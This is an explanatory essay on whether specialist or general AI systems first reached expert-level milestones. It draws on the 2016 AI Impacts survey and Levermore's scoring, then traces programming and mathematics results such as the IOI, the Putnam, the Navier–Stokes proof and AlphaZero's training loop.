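AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) includes 32 "narrow tasks", from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Grace, John Salvatier and three colleagues ran the survey, which 352 researchers answered, and published the main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

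Respondents were to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year "if they chose to", regardless of whether any would.

Some researchers gave the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers for ten of the tasks were:

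| Task | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years (other group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 70% |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from video of the screen | 2 | 5 | 10 | 70% |
| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 3.5 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 10% |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 5 | 10 | 20 | 65% |
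| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 3 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Write a history essay that would get high marks at school | 2 | 7 | 15 | 25% |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27.5% |
| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | 5 | 10 | 20 | 60% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 15 | 35 | 55 | 5% |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 10 | 50 | 90 | 5% |

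The two groups sometimes gave very different forecasts. One gave AI a 50% chance of writing the school essay within seven years, while the other gave it only a 25% chance within ten. The samples were also small. Each researcher saw four random tasks, so even if everyone had answered, only about 44 people would have considered each task, split between the two forms of the question. It is therefore not very surprising if a milestone arrived two or three years before or after its forecast date.

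### Levermore's scoring

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts six and a half years after the survey. A laboratory might still need up to a year to achieve a feasible task, so he compared what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023 with the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated that the surveyed researchers had expected about nine.

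He graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it all to come sooner by the same factor.

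Levermore also reassigned the forecasts to the tasks at random, which gave a score of 0.31. The researchers therefore seem to have known something about which tasks AI would manage first, although he reports only one shuffle. They were worse at judging whole fields. Levermore concluded that text generation and coding had advanced faster than they predicted, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

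His results for individual tasks show the same pattern. Researchers gave eight tasks at least even odds of being feasible in time, and AI met four of them: poker, sorting long lists, grouping unfamiliar images and looking up facts. The four it missed were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. AI also met six milestones that researchers had given less than even odds, four of which involve writing code, answers or explanations.

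The surprises therefore tended to be in the kind of work that language models do. But the games were harder than they sound, because three of the six game-playing tasks that AI had not met limit how much the system may practise, and programs like AlphaGo Zero rely on practice. AlphaGo Zero played five million practice games, roughly 100 times the survey's estimate of 50,000 for the champion Lee Sedol, so it was far from meeting the Go milestone despite its strength.

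### The first systems to meet them

A specialist system was the first to meet the poker milestone. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describes Pluribus, which learned by playing against copies of itself and then beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus never entered the World Series of Poker, but its results against professionals over thousands of hands are better evidence of skill than a title would have been, because luck decides much of any single tournament.

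For another task, the survey asked researchers about a system that watches a short video of a scene and builds a 3D model good enough to show the scene from a very different angle. Levermore labels this task "Generate video from a photograph", which does not match that description. *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) did much of the task from a set of still images. It is extremely specialised, because it trains a new network for every scene.

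For transcription, the best candidate is OpenAI's Whisper, a speech model trained on 680,000 hours of audio. It transcribes many languages and translates speech into English, but it does nothing unrelated to speech. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) claims only that Whisper approaches human accuracy, so whether it met the milestone is debatable.

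In writing Python, a specialist adapted from a general model clearly came first. OpenAI made Codex by training a GPT language model further on public code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) reports that Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3, the general model of the time, solved none. The survey's task was stricter in one way, because the system would get only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, whereas Codex had presumably been trained on many sorting programs.

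OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references, producing *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). On open-ended questions, judges preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. But the milestone requires a comparison with experts on each topic, which those people were not. WebGPT is also hard to classify because it calls a search engine, as a tool-using agent does. It fits better among the adapted specialists because its developers trained it for one job.

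Another milestone in the survey was giving good answers to questions with no definite answer, such as why birth and death rates fall as countries develop. ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022), could do this by the end of that year. Earlier language models arguably could too, because the survey did not specify how good an answer had to be.

In February 2023, Levermore judged that AI had not yet met the school essay milestone. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that GPT-4 had earned the top mark on an American history exam for secondary-school students, which includes essays. GPT-4 is a general system, and nobody had built a specialist one for writing school essays.

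AI matched the best Putnam entrants about 25 years ahead of the median forecast, if a past exam counts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human scored 90. The Chinese company DeepSeek built the system by further training a general model to write and check proofs. The problems had been public for almost a year when the paper came out, so the system's training data might have included some of them.

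The theorem-proving milestone had a median date of 2066. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #189*, in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics and to many others, using an average of three hours of heavy computing per problem. Many of these results may well be publishable in top journals. But mathematicians had already posed these problems, and the survey required the system to come up with the theorems itself. Whether the system is general or specialist depends on whether the same weights also do unrelated work, so the table lists its class as unknown.

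*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes another specialist, a DeepMind program that beat the standard human scores on all 57 games in a widely used Atari test after training on each game separately. Whether it met the milestone is disputed. The milestone covers "all Atari games", of which there are hundreds, and Levermore judged it unmet.

| Milestone | Even odds by | First system | Class | Verdict | Source |
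|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | 2019 | Pluribus, 2019 | Specialist | Met | Brown and Sandholm |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | NeRF, 2020 | Specialist | Met | Mildenhall and colleagues |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | Agent57, 2020 | Specialist | Disputed | Badia and colleagues |
| Write simple Python | 2026 | Codex, 2021 | Adapted specialist | Met | Chen and colleagues |
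| Answer open-ended questions better than an expert | 2026 | WebGPT, 2021 | Adapted specialist | Disputed | Nakano and colleagues |
| Transcribe speech | 2026 | Whisper, 2022 | Specialist | Disputed | Radford and colleagues |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | ChatGPT, 2022 | General model | Disputed | OpenAI |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | GPT-4, 2023 | General model | Met | OpenAI |
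| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | Adapted specialist | Disputed | Shao and colleagues |
| Find and prove publishable theorems | 2066 | An OpenAI system, 2026 | Unknown | Disputed | Mowshowitz |

For four other tasks that Levermore judged to have been met, it is not obvious which system was first. These tasks are grouping unfamiliar images, sorting long lists, answering factual questions better than an expert, and explaining a program's moves in a game.

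Systems have come close to meeting the StarCraft milestone and the two song milestones. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that DeepMind's AlphaStar, a specialist system, ranked above 99.8% of human players. But AlphaStar received data directly from the game instead of watching the screen, and the milestone requires beating the very best players half the time.

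In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. That chart is much smaller than the Top 40, and a chart position also depends on publicity. It would be easier to test whether a system can pass for a particular artist, by asking experienced listeners to pick out the imitation. A commercial song generator that passed would probably count as a specialist, because most such systems produce only music.

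### What the count shows

| Period | Specialist from scratch | Adapted specialist | General model | Tool-using agent | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021–2022 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023–October 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Specialist systems trained from scratch account for all the early achievements and none of the latest ones. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only ten cases and six are disputed. The early achievements also involved games and images, while most of the later ones involved text, so it is unclear from the count whether general training overtook specialist training or the later tasks simply suited it.

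The difficulty of the tasks is more revealing, because most of the 32 milestones require only ordinary human performance, and a system could meet them without being superhuman in any sense. Only about six involve matching or beating the best people in the world: Go, StarCraft, Angry Birds, poker, the Putnam and a five-kilometre race. Two of these are in the table. A specialist trained from scratch was the first to meet the poker milestone, and an adapted specialist was the first to meet the Putnam one. General models were the first to meet the milestones for writing a school essay and giving "good" answers, which are much lower standards. If OpenAI's mathematical results came from a general model, they would be a strong exception to this pattern.

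### How the list tilts the result

A quarter of the 32 tasks concern computer games, board games or poker, which favours specialist systems. No task tests hacking or persuasion, or requires carrying out a long plan in the real world. The list is therefore a poor sample of the abilities that would help an AI seize power, though it is a fair sample of what AI researchers found interesting in 2016.

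Levermore counted a milestone only when someone had publicly met it, not when it became feasible, and he warned that this probably undercounts what laboratories could do. The undercount can also affect whether general or specialist systems get credit for reaching a milestone first. GPT-4 gets the credit for essay writing, for example, but it had no competition from a specialist system. A well-funded team might have been able to build one before 2023, but had little reason to.

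The same lack of interest can delay specialist systems in games. A laboratory whose system has already beaten the world's best Go players gains little from repeating the win with a hundredth of the practice. If a milestone like that remains unmet for years, the cause may be that nobody is trying, so the delay is weak evidence about the limits of specialist systems.

Which system first met the list-sorting milestone may depend on how a judge reads the rules. The survey milestone requires a system that learns to sort lists much longer than any it trained on, "without being given the form of the solution". A language model can easily write a program that sorts a list of any length, but it learned from text that contains many sorting programs. A judge who accepts the program anyway would probably credit a language model. A judge who thinks the training text gave the model the solution would instead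 credit a small research network trained only to sort, if one has met the milestone.

The milestone for explaining a program's moves has a similar problem. It requires explanations that feel "concise and complete to a layman", and a language model can produce those for a chess move without information about why the chess engine chose it.

### The later surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents and in 2023 with 2,778. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of the questions as identical to the earlier ones, so the forecasts are comparable over time. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts or pessimists dominated the sample.

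*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) names three milestones that the 2023 respondents gave at least even odds of being met by 2028. One is producing a song that passes for a popular musician's. In 2016 the median researcher had given this even odds by 2026, so seven years of progress had done little to bring the forecast date closer.

The other two milestones, building a payment-processing website from scratch without help and downloading and fine-tuning a large language model, were not on the 2016 list. Both require a system to write code, run it, find its errors and use other software. The first system to do either was therefore likely to be a tool-using agent or something close to one, just as the first systems to complete the 2016 game tasks were likely to be specialists. If a count included these two milestones, general systems would do better partly because the researchers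 had chosen different tasks.

AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at such venues, so the survey may be missing many of the people who know most about unreleased general models.

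Its best-known forecast is for "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which researchers give this even odds has moved a long way, according to Portfolio:

| Survey | Even odds by |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

These dates depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 survey, the date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for automating every task, even though machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap was similar in the 2016 survey.

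The definition also refers to "machines" in the plural, so a vast collection of specialists like the one Drexler imagined would satisfy it, as would one general model that could do everything. Researchers now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did in 2016, but it is unclear from their forecasts which kind they expect.

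## Purpose-built and general systems in programming and mathematics

The survey milestones often show only who happened to try a task first. Programming and mathematics allow a closer comparison because developers have tried both purpose-built and general systems on the same problems. Nearly all the recent purpose-built systems contain a language model, so the comparison is mostly between general models and systems that adapt such models to one subject. The two differ in whether people designed a strategy for the subject or left the model to work one out.

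### Two attempts at one informatics olympiad

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students write programs to solve six algorithmic problems. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi under the students' conditions, with ten hours and at most 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how engineers built the system from o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering:

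1. They continued o1's reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems.
2. They split each contest problem into its separately scored parts, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each part.
3. The model also wrote 256 test inputs for each part, and software grouped together the programs that gave identical outputs.
4. A formula tuned on earlier olympiads ranked the groups and chose what to submit.

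o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs picked at random would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi had written programs good enough for gold, but its selection software did not select them under the original limit.

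OpenAI later gave the same problems to its next general model, o3, which scored 395.64 with 50 submissions. Engineers gave o3 no olympiad strategy. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken o3 the most computation to write. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the outputs, which it had learned to do in training.

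This result shows that a newer general model beat an older specialist, but not that specialisation adds nothing. OpenAI had trained o3 with more computing power and on more recent data than o1-ioi. It also tested o3 after the contest, though a search found none of the problems in o3's training data. OpenAI did not report o3's score with o1-ioi's selection software, which might have raised the score further.

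Simulated contests on the website CodeForces give a better idea of what each addition was worth.

| System | Rating | Percentile of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| The same, with the full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
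| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points. Only 134 of those points came from extra training, and the rest came from choosing well among many programs. The next general model was rated 1,051 points higher than o1 without using either method.

Hand-built methods for selecting among a model's answers can still make up for a weaker model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes a system much like o1-ioi's, which generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups. The system reached gold level at the 2025 olympiad using gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. OpenAI said its own entry that year used general models with no special training for the contest, and would have placed sixth among the human contestants.

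Contest results were a disputed measure of AI ability in early 2025. For *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), olympiad medallists examined where models failed. Without external tools, the best model solved 53% of medium problems at the first attempt and none of the hard ones. The medallists thought the models wrote code accurately but reasoned poorly about unfamiliar algorithms.

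In September 2025, OpenAI said its models had solved all 12 problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest's World Finals within the time limit, while the best student team solved 11. GPT-5, which was already on sale, solved 11 of them, and an experimental model solved the hardest. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved ten. All three were general models, and OpenAI said it had not trained either of its models for the contest. Now that a perfect score has been reported, the World Finals cannot measure further progress by the best systems. But the human teams were students, and in July 2025 a human programmer had finished ahead of an OpenAI model, which came second, in a ten-hour contest on optimisation problems.

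### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

In mathematics, the leading system of 2024, AlphaProof, was more specialised. It works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. A learning system can therefore use the checker to test whether it has succeeded without human marking, much as it can use the rules in Go.

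Training AlphaProof required far more problems than people had written in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini fine-tuned for translation turned about one million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones by producing many versions of each. A wrong translation could still be useful for practice, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

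*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. At each point in a proof, a neural network suggests next steps and estimates how promising the position is. A search similar to AlphaZero's explores the better options, and Lean rejects any invalid step. When the search finds a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest the steps that led to it. The stronger network then guides searches on harder problems.

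For the most difficult problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the test. It generated many variants of the target problem, such as special cases and simpler versions, and specialised the network to that problem by running the same reinforcement learning on the variants alone. For a claim about all whole numbers, for instance, it might practise on the claim for even numbers.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They scored 28 points, which is silver-medal standard and one point short of gold. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

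### The 2025 contests

A year later, general models reached gold level while reading the problems and writing the proofs in English. *AlphaProof at the IMO*, a retrospective on a personal website, recounts that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both did this in July 2025. Each solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit.

Purpose-built provers had not fallen behind general systems in score. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits Harmonic's Aristotle with gold-level performance on the same olympiad. Aristotle combines a fine-tuned model that searches for Lean proofs with a second process that reasons informally. Lean guarantees that its proofs are correct, whereas human graders had to check those from Google and OpenAI. A few human contestants solved all six problems, so none of these systems was yet better than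 the best students.

In the December 2025 Putnam contest for university students, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems in Lean, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11. AxiomProver is a purpose-built system from a mathematics company. Numina-Lean-Agent is open-source and gives Lean tools to Claude, a general model that Anthropic sells mainly for other work. The tie suggests that by the end of 2025 a developer could get most of a specialist prover's ability by buying access to a general model. Because both systems solved every problem, the contest can't show which would do better on harder ones.

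FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, left more room for scores to rise. Each problem has an answer that a program can check, which suits a model that reasons in ordinary language better than a prover that needs a theorem to start from. The best score was about 5% when Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version by September 2026. This is good evidence of rapid progress but weaker evidence of how Astra compares with rivals, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems.

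### The unit-distance problem

Contest problems have known solutions, so the harder test is a problem that nobody has solved. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Call the largest possible number *u*(*n*). Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a way to scale the grid that gives about

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

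pairs, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero, so this is only slightly faster than growth in proportion to *n*. Erdős conjectured that nothing could do substantially better, and for nearly 80 years most mathematicians agreed.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's proof constructs arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a positive number that stays the same as *n* grows. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The new construction replaces them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and so produce more pairs at the same distance. Outside mathematicians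 checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

OpenAI credits the result to a "general-purpose reasoning model" that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or equipped with software to search for proofs. This problem was one of a collection of Erdős's problems that OpenAI gave the model. By OpenAI's account, the model produced the result alone, which makes this the clearest case of a general model doing something no person has done. Adapted specialists had already improved on smaller open problems, as AlphaEvolve did in 2025, but OpenAI describes this as the first prominent open problem that AI solved by itself.

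It is hard to tell from a list of successes how often a model fails. In August 2026, OpenAI published an early version of Astra's solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI said each solution cost under $2,000. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

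### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, with suitable units, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *f*,  ∇ · *u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, ν the viscosity and *f* any outside force. The open question was whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with $1 million for each. A solver can win by proving that unforced flows always stay smooth (versions A and B) or by finding a flow that breaks down, in which case a smooth outside force is allowed (versions C and D).

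On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of version C that also settles version D. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as its core shrinks and speeds up. The terms in the equation become very large but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth and the total energy stays finite.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how people and agents divided the work. The effort began on 1 September, after staff heard rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. They set an unreleased model, stronger than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open ones. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

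Staff assigned different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents, which could search a stored copy of the internet, run code and send messages within their group. They also set some easier problems. About 100 agents spent some 50 hours on one of these and showed that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down with no outside force. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other problems, gave them the Euler solution and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to other groups.

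The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars. Willison (2026) used Astra's public prices to estimate that the whole effort cost $15 million. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

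People therefore chose the problems, decided when to concentrate on one, and moved ideas between groups. OpenAI doesn't say that they supplied any of the mathematics. Their role was more like a research director's than a co-author's, but without their decisions the agents might have spent the week on the wrong problem.

### Who deserves the credit

The agents also relied on ideas that mathematicians had already published. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to build a singularity from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow, but the outside force it needed was not smooth enough to meet the Clay Institute's requirements. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to theirs and to work by Fan Zheng. The agents' contribution was still large, because experts had failed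 at the remaining step of making the force smooth.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had taken a similar step on a related problem. They had worked for nearly a year with both Claude and Codex, and by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. They published it earlier than planned, hours before OpenAI's announcement, because word of their progress had reached OpenAI.

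Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. He said OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data but did not answer his question about training. OpenAI has publicly said that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the sessions helped improve its models. It also points out that its Euler result is different because it involves no outside force, and it recognises the pair's priority on theirs.

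Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The co-author dispute is irrelevant to what the model could do, but the training question matters because a model that had learned from the pair's drafts would have started much closer to a solution.

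### What Lean has verified

The Lean proof is strong evidence that the theorem is true. It does not guarantee the 165-page written proof, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate. They start with a simple example. A user claims that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²

and asks ChatGPT to put the argument into Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since the correct one is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). ChatGPT silently corrects it and returns a valid Lean proof, so the user's faulty argument appears to have passed.

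Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof. At one point the written proof bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, whereas the closest Lean result needs *m* + 5 and is therefore weaker. At another point, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that mathematicians should review it like any other.

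Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, part of the credit would go to GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI already sells, because it would have done some original mathematics while turning the paper into Lean.

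Some mathematicians also question whether version C is the problem that matters. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, so it would never move without an outside force. Scientific American reported that the Clay problem "as written, is solved", but that many experts think of the problem as having no outside force, and that the method may not work without one. Clay's rules for the prize require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, as NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* explains, and OpenAI does not intend to claim it.

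On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with an internal version of Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the Lean proof is 17 million lines long. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

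Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts a 1969 proof of a similar statement. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. Because they worked together, the result can't show what either could have done alone. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also circulated a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, that mathematicians are still checking. If his proof is correct, a person can still match AI on at least one of the hardest problems in the subject, though probably not as quickly.

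OpenAI's October claim about another Millennium problem has less support. The company said a model had solved part of it by proving that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists consider it. Until others can examine the proof, the claim should not count as evidence for either kind of system.

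### The objection from hidden training

A sceptic could argue that these general models are in effect specialists. Computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, so developers have the most reason to use reinforcement learning in those fields. A model that OpenAI did not train "specifically for mathematics" may still have been trained more on mathematics than AlphaProof was.

Little information about this training is public. OpenAI reported in a 2025 paper that more reinforcement learning made o1 better at competition mathematics, but did not specify how much of the training was mathematical. The unit-distance announcement omits what the model was trained on. OpenAI has disclosed that training of the Navier–Stokes model began on 28 August and that a further-trained version replaced the first during the effort.

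Google DeepMind said it trained its 2025 olympiad model, a version of Gemini, on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions, and added general advice on olympiad problems to its instructions. The Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained its R1 model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's models very likely had similar training.

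This doesn't make them specialist systems, because the same weights also do unrelated work. GPT-5, for example, matched the best student team at the World Finals and did well on its own in Microsoft's medical study. No chess engine or Lean prover has a second skill like that. The Navier–Stokes model is probably general too, but OpenAI has published too little about what else it can do to classify it yet.

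The objection more seriously weakens the claim that general models reached these results by carrying over skills from other subjects. In Ngo's terms, their skill at mathematics could be task-based. The unit-distance proof applied ideas from number theory to geometry, which is transfer, but only within mathematics. To measure transfer from other subjects, a developer could train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power, leave mathematics out of one copy's reinforcement learning, and compare their proofs. No company has published such a test on a frontier model.

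Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would make sense if most of the progress comes from training on problems that can be marked automatically.

### Whether the record fits Shah's forecast

Shah expected structured systems to lead on a task at first and unified ones to overtake them as computing power grew. Programming fits this well. DeepMind's AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem and used hand-written rules to pick ten. o1-ioi refined the approach, and o3 then did better without it. General models overtook structured systems while the structured systems were still below the best human programmers, so a general model was the first to beat the best team at the World Finals. Samadi and colleagues' result also fits, because they added structure to a weaker model, where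 Shah would expect it to help most.

Mathematics fits this pattern less neatly. AlphaProof, a purpose-built system, led in 2024, and general models caught up in 2025 with fewer aids. But purpose-built provers stayed level with them through that year's Putnam, and DeepSeekMath-V2, an adapted specialist, outscored the best human on a past Putnam exam. General models took a clear lead only in 2026, and only on famous open problems. By then the companies with the most computing power were putting it into general models, and nobody had tried a system like AlphaProof on that scale. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the lead came from the general approach and how much from the extra computing power.

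A single model with no special software had solved the unit-distance problem, but the harder Navier–Stokes problem took thousands of agents in separate groups, and people who passed ideas between the groups. Shah had predicted something like this for harder tasks. The agents were copies of one model, however, while AlphaProof's components were built for mathematics. If Shah's forecast holds, a later model should be able to prove a theorem of this difficulty from one prompt, without the groups or the people directing them.

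## Specialist records in games, protein science and weather

Specialist systems were the first to outperform human experts in board games, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, and they still lead general models in all three, although general models have caught up with purpose-built systems in programming and mathematics. Specialist systems may also be the first to surpass people in other fields, or these three may suit them unusually well.

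### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and an untrained neural network. It then plays against itself in a loop:

1. The network proposes moves. It gives each legal move *a* a probability *P*(*a*) and estimates the game's result as a number *v* between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).
2. A search improves on the proposal. It looks ahead about 800 times, follows promising moves and uses the network to judge the positions they lead to.
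3. The program plays a move that the search tried often, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends with a result *z*.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its proposals come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results.

At each step of the look-ahead, the search picks the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)),

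where *Q*(*a*) is the average outcome so far after that move, *n*(*a*) is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the number of tries for all moves together, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The search therefore explores those moves early and later concentrates on whatever has worked best.

Training then reduces

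(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *P*(*a*),

where π(*a*) is the share of look-aheads that began with move *a*. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search discovers that it wins and spends 60% of its look-aheads on it. Training raises the 2% towards 60%. In similar positions the network will then propose the sacrifice immediately, and the search can spend its effort on what comes next.

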